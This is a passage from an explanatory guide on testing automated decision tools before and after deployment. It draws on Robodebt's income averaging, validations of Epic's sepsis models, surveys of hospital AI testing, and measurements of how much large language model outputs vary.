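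Wang and colleagues also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Both sides therefore need an honest measurement of the present process, but they still differ over what to do when nobody has made one. This disagreement hardly matters when a travel company is choosing whom to send adverts, but for pre-trial detention it seems right that the institution should have to produce the evidence before it uses the system.

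### Robodebt

A person's earnings in a particular fortnight are a fact, often recorded by their employer, so Robodebt did not have to predict anything. Officials used an average instead of the actual figure. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, investigated how this happened, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

For years, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared the income that welfare recipients reported with what their employers told the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, officers took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the mismatch, required the employer to give more detailed pay information. In 2015 the department proposed to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years with as little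 staff involvement as possible.

Under the new scheme, the recipient got a letter with instructions to explain the mismatch online. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the system averaged the employer's total over the work period the employer had reported, which was often the whole financial year. It then demanded repayment of the supposed overpayment. People who confirmed the annual figure because it was correct could get a debt in the same way.

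A hypothetical worker earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no wages. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight.

- Wages for the year: 13 × A$1,600 = A$20,800
- Average per fortnight: A$20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800
- Alleged overpayment per fortnight on benefit: 0.5 × (A$800 − A$100) = A$350
- Alleged debt: 13 × A$350 = A$4,550

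The worker actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$5,005.

Australia's Social Security Act bases benefit on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the Act. Policy staff advised that it did not accord with the Act and could produce wrong debts. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet said it needed none. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

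Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had signed the February briefing. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the commission's finding that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. Morrison has rejected the commission's criticisms of him.

Officials could also have stopped after the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact, so the system would probably average the income of most people it wrote to. The department did not properly evaluate the pilots, and in September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

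By then newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service had explained the averaging error to the minister in writing. The commission finds that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at this point. Instead, the Department of Social Services obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no legislation or case to support this.

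While investigating the scheme, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, asked for the earlier advice. The department handed it over with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers cited that report for years. Meanwhile, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal, and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so those recipients were unlikely to hear of them.

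In August 2018 a law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it. Amato and another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to court, and in September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government did not stop raising debts on that basis until November.

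According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them and later repaid it. The government had expected the scheme to save A$4.7 billion, but according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

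Refunds did not compensate people for the stress or for going without the money. A class action settlement approved in 2021 paid them about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid money can take a fixed A$1,750 or seek an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them, if a robodebt materially contributed to the death.

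SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000 and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This cost is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money that nobody owed. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

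### Three tests for a rule

The easiest test is to work a few cases by hand. Someone who knows benefits law invents some claimants and calculates the right answers on paper before looking at the system's output. In these examples, each person spends 13 fortnights on a full benefit of A$600 and the other 13 off it.

| Claimant | Wages per fortnight on benefit | Wages per fortnight off benefit | Correct debt | Debt from averaging |
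|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, reported no wages | A$800 | A$800 | A$4,550 | A$4,550 |
| Lost job, truthfully reported no wages | A$0 | A$1,600 | A$0 | A$4,550 |
| Earned more on benefit, reported no wages | A$1,200 | A$400 | A$7,150 | A$4,550 |

All three claimants earned A$20,800 over the year, so averaging gives them the same debt. That debt is correct for the steady earner, but the person who lost a job owes nothing and the third claimant owes A$2,600 more. An official could do these calculations in an afternoon.

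A tester who tried only people with steady earnings would have passed Robodebt. Testers should ask what the rule assumes and include people for whom the assumption is false. Averaging assumes stable earnings all year. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, calls this especially unlikely for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Testers should also include messy records. Robodebt sometimes counted the same wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and a test case with two spellings of one employer might have revealed that.

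The second test is review by a lawyer who knows the field and sees the actual calculation. A lawyer who saw only the 2015 Cabinet proposal would not have known to object to averaging, because the proposal did not mention it. The lawyer should name the provision that allows each step, which the 2017 opinion did not do.

Robodebt's lawyers found the error before launch, but officials went ahead anyway. Legal advice has to reach the people who approve the system, and the lawyers who give it need enough independence to stand by it under pressure. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the royal commission found the in-house legal teams "compromised". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching any advice on the need for new legislation to the proposal that goes to Cabinet, and making the rules and algorithms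 behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

The third test is to run the rule on old cases whose correct answers the institution already knows. The department had many such cases among the files its officers had reviewed each year, some with detailed pay information from employers. It could have set the officers' results aside, calculated the debts again from averaged annual incomes, and compared the two. If averaging got half of such cases wrong, a random sample of ten would have a one in 1,024 chance of showing no errors.

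Officers had picked those files because they looked suspicious, so the files probably contained more real debts than the other mismatches did, and testing on them alone might have made averaging look more accurate than it was. The department would also have needed a random sample of the 866,857 mismatches, with officers working out each one from payslips.

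## Measuring accuracy on the institution's own cases

Checking ten files might have been enough to expose the problem with Robodebt's averaging, because the rule was wrong so often. A tool that is usually right is harder to judge. To find out how often it fails and for whom, an institution needs hundreds or thousands of cases with known answers. Those cases should be the institution's own. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis tool this way, using their own patients.

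### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients who get fluids and antibiotics early are less likely to die of it. Epic's model, released in 2018, gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes so that staff can act before the illness is obvious. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

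Wong, Otles and colleagues reported their test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis from official surveillance criteria and from diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The AUC was 0.63. They then counted an alert whenever a score reached 6, which is within the range Epic recommended. For every 10,000 stays, their results come to:

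| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 1,594 | 1,813 |
| No alert | 444 | 7,743 | 8,187 |
| Total | 664 | 9,336 | 10,000 |

(Because of rounding, two of the totals are off by one.) The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were wrong. Doctors had also spotted many of the 219 cases it caught. Only 48 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to look into about 38 alerts to find one patient the model could have helped.

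Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. Epic also said that the model would probably have caught 183 patients in the study (the same 48 in 10,000) whom staff might otherwise have missed.

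The last point deserves more credit than it usually gets. If a nurse needs five minutes to check an alert, 38 alerts take about three hours, and many hospitals would spend that time for a fair chance of saving someone's life. But nurses who see seven false alarms for every real case may stop checking. The argument about thresholds is weaker. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and although a higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, the model already missed two-thirds of the cases and would have missed more.

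### Why a supplier's figures may not carry over

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers acknowledged that Epic had not made up its numbers and attributed the gap partly to the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. A supplier's accuracy figure can therefore be correct but measure something other than what the hospital needs to predict.

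Another cause was the antibiotics input, which reflected what doctors already suspected. This is called leakage, when inputs contain information nobody would have when the prediction is needed. To find leakage, a tester can list when each input enters the record and who enters it, then score the model using only data recorded before staff first acted.

Patients also differ between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected results for the sepsis model from nine hospitals in one network, where its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the worst results also had the most sepsis, around 12% of patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or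 several illnesses, probably because such patients often have abnormal readings for other reasons. This differs from the effect of the base rate on positive predictive value, because the model itself got worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

A model works from patient records, so identical patients can look different in its data. If nurses at one hospital enter blood pressure at the bedside and nurses at another enter it at the end of the shift, the second hospital's model will get the readings hours late. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, warns that a hospital can create similar problems for itself by changing how it sets up its record system or codes diagnoses.

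Some suppliers' figures do prove accurate. Patel and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.79 across seven studies for another Epic tool, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. Epic's own figure was 0.80. For a tool that predicts death, to help plan end-of-life care, they found 0.76, while Epic reported 0.89. A hospital that read only the sales documents could not have known which of Epic's two figures to trust.

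### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 to deal with the faults in the first, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new model on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last three columns give the study's rates as approximate counts per 10,000 visits.

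| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Sepsis cases | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 410 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 640 | 260 | 1,100 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 350 | 140 | 600 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 180 | 70 | 400 |

The new model beat the old one at all four systems on the same patients. At Michigan it caught 60% of cases, while the old model in the earlier study caught 33% with roughly the same number of false alarms, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. Most of the improvement remained when Wong and colleagues checked for leakage. When they counted only predictions made up to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

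The threshold column shows the best reason to test locally. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer, and nothing on the screen would have shown that cases were being missed.

The table also slightly overstates the model's performance, because Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by the end of the first hour. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. The model can't give a reliable score that early without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they get one. If Michigan's figures included these patients, the model would have caught about 42% of all cases there. Staff had probably begun to treat many of them already, so an alert might not have added much. Nobody knows yet whether the new model saves lives, since the study did not measure deaths prevented.

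### Choosing the cases and the right answers

A local validation starts with a sample of cases like those the system will handle. The simplest sample is a random draw from the past year, or every case from a recent period. Either one preserves the base rate, so the tester can calculate the positive predictive value directly from the results. But the sample will contain few examples of a rare condition, which makes the sensitivity estimate imprecise. If 2% of housing support claims are overpaid, 1,000 random claims contain about 20 overpayments. A tool that finds 18 of 20 has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

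The benefits office could instead test the tool on 200 known overpayments from its files and a few hundred correct claims. It would learn much more about sensitivity for the same amount of work, but it would have to calculate the positive predictive value from the true base rate. Officers also found those 200 overpayments without the tool, so they may be the easy ones to find. A random sample is safer if the office can check one that is big enough. In either case, the tester should count the claims that the tool couldn't process, since staff will have to deal with those too.

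Wong and colleagues used computer-readable criteria as their reference standard, because nobody could read 227,091 patient files. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered both antibiotics and a culture to look for infection. So if every doctor missed a patient's sepsis, a correct alert about that patient counted as a false alarm.

Experts can find such patients by reading the files, but their time is expensive. Two doctors who each spend 15 minutes on each of 300 files need 150 hours in total. They should work separately, without seeing the tool's output, and a third should settle their disagreements. A sensible compromise is to label all the cases automatically and have experts read a random few hundred, including some that neither the tool nor the staff flagged.

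The standard also has to be independent of the tool, which is much easier to achieve before the tool goes live than after. A live alert may prompt a nurse to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders make the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would have preferred to run both versions silently, with the scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

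### Setting the pass mark before looking

The institution should write down its measures and pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise it is easy to choose a measure that makes the tool look good. A useless tool with a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least one.

The AUC is handy for comparing two products, because it covers every possible threshold. But a nurse works with one threshold, so the pass mark should be about sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold the hospital will use. Choosing that threshold means deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worthwhile when the patient's risk *p* satisfies

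*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1).

A hospital that considers a missed case of sepsis 19 times as bad as a false alarm should want an alert at any risk above 5%. A benefits office that considers a needless enquiry as bad as a missed £50 overpayment should enquire only when the chance of an overpayment is above 50%. Doctors, benefits officers and preferably some of the people affected have to choose this ratio, *k*, because data scientists can't work it out. They should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the result on another, because a threshold tends to look a bit better on the cases that helped to set it.

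Institutions also have to decide what to count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the new Epic model silently and without tuning at three hospitals around Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. They analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways.

When the researchers counted by patient, they took each sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before the illness began, and every other patient's highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each correct one. When they counted by score, they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one.

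Counting by patient makes sense if an alert puts someone on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If a nurse is supposed to respond within the hour, counting by score is closer to what the nurse will experience. Tuttle and colleagues believe that the usual count by patient makes models look better than they are, because it uses a score selected after the outcome is known.

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to spare the staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alarms muted later alerts that would have been useful. Other hospitals may get a different result, but a hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting on.

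The tester runs the exact version of the tool that staff will use, with the same settings, on records as they stood at the time, before any later corrections. A language model may need several runs per case because it can answer the same question differently. If the tool fails and the supplier adjusts it, the institution needs new cases for the next test.

### Subgroups and calibration

Tuttle and colleagues also broke down their results by age, sex and race. These are their figures for age, at the same threshold of 25:

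| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The model missed about two-thirds of the youngest patients with sepsis. Its AUC for them was as good as for any other age group, so it ranked them well, but the threshold was too high for them. A lower threshold for young patients might fix most of this. Among patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, about a third got a false alarm. The model is worse at telling which patients in this older group have sepsis, so changing the threshold wouldn't help much.

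The differences by race are harder to interpret. Sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 63% for white patients, which Tuttle and colleagues describe as similar performance. But only 77 Black patients had sepsis, so the true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 49% to 70%. The data are compatible with no gap or with a gap of more than ten points.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. Suppose that only nine do, and that the model roughly doubles everyone's risk. This wouldn't affect its AUC, because doubling every number leaves the order unchanged. But a hospital that wanted alerts at a risk of 5% would get them at a true risk of about 2.5%, and its staff would face many more alerts than planned.

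To check calibration, the tester sorts the cases into bands of predicted risk and compares the prediction in each band with how often the outcome occurred. Epic's newer model gives a score from 0 to 100 that is not meant as a probability, so a hospital first has to find out what risk each score corresponds to among its own patients. It can also recalibrate a model by mapping the scores onto local results. That usually makes the predictions more accurate, but the supplier never tested the recalibrated model, and the hospital has to check the new mapping on cases it didn't use to make it.

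### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose the benefits office tests its tool on 300 random claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. With any higher error rate, the office would have seen at least one error more than 95% of the time. So it can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

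| Cases tested, no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Errors this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The tool may well make far fewer than 10,000 errors in a million decisions, but the test of 300 can't rule out that many. A single error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes a random sample and a correct reference standard, so the result is less reliable if the 300 claims all came from one office in one week, or if the experts get one case in 50 wrong.

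Very few institutions can pay experts to read 30,000 files. If a rare error could kill someone or make a family homeless, testing alone will almost never show that the error is rare enough, so the institution also needs ways to catch it before it does harm.

A random sample gives a less certain error rate for small groups. In the invented benefits office, 15% of claimants receive a disability allowance, so a random sample of 300 claims includes about 45 of theirs. If the tool gets all 45 right, its error rate for this group could still be as high as 6.4%. Claimants who need an interpreter might make up 1% of the total, or about three claims in the sample. If the tool gets all three right, its error rate for them could still be as high as 63%. To make the same claim about each group as about all claimants, the office would need 300 cases from that group with no errors.

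The office could draw 300 claims with the allowance and 300 without, but it must then weight the results. Suppose the tool gets 30 of the first 300 wrong (10%) and six of the others (2%). Combining them gives 36 errors in 600, or 6%, which is too high because half the sample has the allowance, compared with 15% of all claims. The correct overall rate is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 3.2%. The office should report all three rates with their margins of error, and compare its pass mark with the pessimistic end of each range. A small sample then makes it harder for a tool to pass, which gives whoever wants the tool approved a reason to pay for a bigger one.

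### Which hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

A year later, the share of users that had tested all or most of their models was higher, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), a brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues for ONC, the US government's office for health information technology.

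| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all hospitals | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, all hospitals | 44% | 57% |
| Accuracy, hospitals in a larger system | 66% | 76% |
| Accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |

Most of the progress was in hospitals that belong to a larger system, and independent hospitals made none. Fewer independent hospitals use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of those in systems), which somewhat limits the harm. Chang and colleagues' figures are the latest on testing. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, but it does not cover testing.

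These surveys probably make testing look more thorough than it is. Hospitals described their own work, and the question did not define an evaluation, so a hospital that looked at 30 patients could give the same answer as one that looked at 30,000. The question also asked about data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could say yes because of a test at a large, distant one in the same system. In 2024, 15% of hospitals didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy.

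Poorer hospitals test their AI models less mainly because they lack staff with the skills to do it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that build their own models. Nong and her colleagues point out that building a model and testing one take similar skills. A rural hospital that buys its model ready-made often has nobody with those skills, even though its patients may differ the most from those whose data the supplier used to train the model. Hospitals were also less likely to test if they used models for billing or outpatient follow-up, perhaps because they wrongly assumed administrative tools were harmless.

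### Sharing the work

A small hospital could fairly object that it can't do all this, and that it makes little sense for hundreds of hospitals to repeat the same test. A hospital with 3,000 visits a year and sepsis in 3% of them sees 90 cases a year. It would need about 370 cases, or four years' worth, to measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five points, and by then Epic may well have released another version.

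Hospitals can pool their results instead. In Wong and colleagues' study, each health system ran the same analysis on its own patients and shared only the results, not patient data. A larger institution can also help a smaller one. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's sepsis model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. A shared laboratory could do the most expensive work once for everybody, such as looking for leakage, paying experts to read files and collecting enough cases from small groups. If ten hospitals each have 30 cases from a minority group, the combined results from 300 cases could show something that no hospital could learn from its own 30.

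Pooled results can still hide poor performance at one hospital. Patel and colleagues found that the old sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, but an AUC of 0.54 at the worst of the network's nine hospitals, which the average would have badly misled. *Evaluation and Monitoring* goes further and says that institutions must validate a model on their own data, even if the supplier tested it at similar places. That seems right for the threshold and the data feed, which vary between hospitals, but too strict for everything else if a rural hospital's alternative is no test at all.

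The small hospital's remaining checks take little work. It can run the model on its last 1,000 patients and count the alerts, which doesn't require a reference standard or any expert's time. If similar hospitals in the shared study had alerts for 8% of patients and this one has them for 19%, its patients, records or settings are different, and it should find out why before launch. A normal number of alerts doesn't prove that they are for the right patients, so a doctor should also read perhaps 50 flagged files and 50 others. A hundred files are too few to establish an error rate of 1%, but they have a good chance of exposing a model that reads the wrong column or misses most of the cases it should find.

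## Testing language models whose answers vary

A sepsis model gives each patient a risk score, which a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are harder to test because they write text about almost anything. A benefits officer can use the same model to sort complaints and to draft a refusal letter, and a good score for sorting doesn't show that it drafts letters well. The model may also answer the same question differently the next day, or when someone rewords it. The supplier can also change the model without changing its name.

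### Errors in free text

In May 2026, Ontario's auditor general published test results for 20 products that listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. Testers found at least one problem with every product, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). More than half recorded incorrect medical information, 45% made something up and 30% left something out. CP24 (2026) reports that most of the products wrote down a different drug from the one in the test conversation, and that some added blood tests or a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned.

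The 45% figure means that nine of the 20 products made something up at least once during the test, not that 45% of notes contain inventions. A product that did so once counts the same as one that did so in every note. A clinic needs to know how often each kind of error occurs in the notes of the product it wants to buy.

One overall error rate isn't much use. Suppose 20 of 200 clinic notes contain a mistake. If all 20 are misspelled street names, the clinic can probably accept them, but if five are wrong drugs, it can't. The clinic should set a separate pass mark for each kind of error and decide beforehand which kinds it won't accept at all.

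### Eight ways to ask the same question

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how much a model's answers vary on a simple task. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had to assign one of 21 policy topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. People had already labelled these questions for a research project.

Yorke compared eight configurations, each a combination of instructions and answer format. The default gave the model a full description of each topic, a rule for choosing between topics and six worked examples. The other seven made changes a sensible colleague might make, such as leaving out the examples, asking the model to reason first, or mentioning the historical period.

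Different configurations gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions, although their accuracy against the human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences. The accuracy figures alone would not show this disagreement. These figures cover 1,199 questions because one answer was missing, and some were calculated from Yorke's results.

| Labels from the eight configurations | Questions |
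|---|---|
| All the same, and matching the human label | 717 |
| All the same, but different from the human label | 191 |
| Mixed, with some matching the human label | 215 |
| Mixed, with none matching the human label | 76 |

The 191 questions show that agreement between configurations is not a reliable substitute for expert answers. All eight configurations use the same model, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the human labels may also be wrong or debatable. In 2006 an MP asked for help for women facing violence at home and described a refuge that was running out of money. The human label was Law and Crime. Five configurations chose the same label and three chose Social Welfare, which also seems reasonable.

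When Yorke kept only the 908 questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. The default was right on only about 40% of the disputed questions, so disagreement is a useful sign that a person should review a case. But a supplier who leaves those cases out of the accuracy figure is reporting accuracy on an easier task. About half of the default's errors were among the 908, so a person who checked only the disputed questions would miss them.

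Yorke then ran the default five more times without changing anything. The temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, was zero, which many people expect to make the answers identical. On average, two runs still disagreed on 2.78% of labels, and 65 questions (5.4%) changed label at least once. At the 2.78% rate, an office that sorts 100,000 letters a year would put about 2,800 of them in a different pile on a second run.

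Institutions often plan to deal with uncertain answers by sending them to a person. Yorke tried a rule that flagged an answer if the model, while writing it, assigned a probability below 0.99 to a topic code. Across the eight configurations, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of answers. Under the default, it flagged 36.0%, and 83.6% of the rest were correct. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest were correct, almost the same as for all answers. One likely reason is that the rule read the probability before the model reached its final answer. An office that copied the rule could easily make the same mistake and send almost no answers to its reviewers.

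The same five topics were the largest under every configuration, so any of them would have given a minister a rough picture. Under three configurations, however, International Affairs overtook Government Operations as the largest topic, which never happened in the five repeats. Questions about public lands almost disappeared, because 440 of the 480 labels for them differed from the human ones. This was found by comparing the model's labels with human labels, and repeating the test would not have revealed it.

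The experiment covers one task and one model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a 2026 model might well be more accurate or more consistent. Yorke had to leave out nine of the original 17 configurations because the deletion of a cloud account destroyed some of the outputs. The repeats took place in September 2026, five months after the main experiment, and Yorke had not fixed the model's exact version. The alternative configurations differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels, more than 2.78%, but the gap only roughly measures how much the instructions mattered.

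### Newer models and the format of the test

Newer models can still be very sensitive to the form of a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of an asthma attack that needed emergency care. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in four of 25 runs when it had to reply with a letter from A to D, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care in the letter format but recommended it in all 25 runs in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

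Free text is not always the better test. On 60 cases from another team's study, six models did slightly worse in free text (78.7%) than with the original exam-style prompt (81.8%), partly because of how the answers were marked. The marking scale had categories for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and for going to the emergency department now, but none for seeing a doctor the same day. On the four clearest emergencies, every free-text answer marked as not urgent enough had advised seeing a doctor the same day. Two AI models marked the free-text answers, and they disagreed on 11.5% of them.

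An institution should test the model in the format its staff or the public will use. If another model marks the answers, experts should also mark a sample themselves, including answers that the AI marker passed.

### A test protocol

Suppose the invented benefits office wants a language model to sort complaints by topic, so that managers can move staff to the biggest problem. It could test the model like this.

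1. Pin the version, which means choosing a dated release of the model instead of a general name that the supplier can point at something new. Record it together with the instructions, the settings and any documents or search tools the model can use.
2. Run the same complaints at least five times with nothing changed, and report how often two runs disagree.
3. Reword the instructions in several sensible ways and run the complaints again.
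4. Score every run against the answers of experts who haven't seen the model's, as with any other reference standard.
5. List the complaints that the test left out, with the reasons, and give the accuracy with and without them.
6. Make the decision that the outputs are for, once with each set of outputs, and see whether it changes.

Testers cannot always identify the exact version of a model. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao through their ordinary web pages, which did not show the exact version, so they could record only the names on the screen. An institution that wants a fixed version will usually have to connect to the model another way, and should ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice before withdrawing that version.

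Five runs are a minimum. If the model gives an unusual answer to a particular complaint one time in ten, there is about a 41% chance that five runs will include both answers. With 20 runs, the chance is 88%. The share of cases that ever change label, such as Yorke's 5.4%, therefore rises as testers add runs, while the average disagreement between two runs does not. Yorke notes that a guide for public auditors recommends running the same prompt several times but sets no standard measure of agreement.

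Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems, GPT-5.5 was the most consistent and the most accurate, but like the others it made major safety errors.

For the last step, suppose two experts label 1,000 random complaints, and the office tries three sets of instructions. These results are invented.

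| | Accuracy | Late payments | Wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 26% | 33% |
| Instructions A | 84% | 31% | 27% |
| Instructions B | 85% | 28% | 30% |
| Instructions C | 83% | 30% | 28% |

All three sets of instructions look equally good by accuracy, but with A or C, the managers would move staff to late payments when wrong amounts are the bigger problem. They could safely use the model to find complaints about either subject for a person to read. They should not use it to decide which subject is the bigger problem, and they don't need to, because they already have the experts' 1,000 labels.

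### When to test again

The office should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model version, or its own staff change the instructions, the settings or the documents the model uses. It should also retest before using the model for a new task or a new group of people. Small changes still need a test, though it can be a small one.

The office could check for unannounced changes by running the same 500 labelled complaints through the system every month. If two runs of the unchanged system normally disagree on 3% of them, about 15 answers should differ from the original run. If 45 differ one month, something has almost certainly changed. Accuracy might have stayed the same or even risen, but the old test results no longer describe the system that staff are using.

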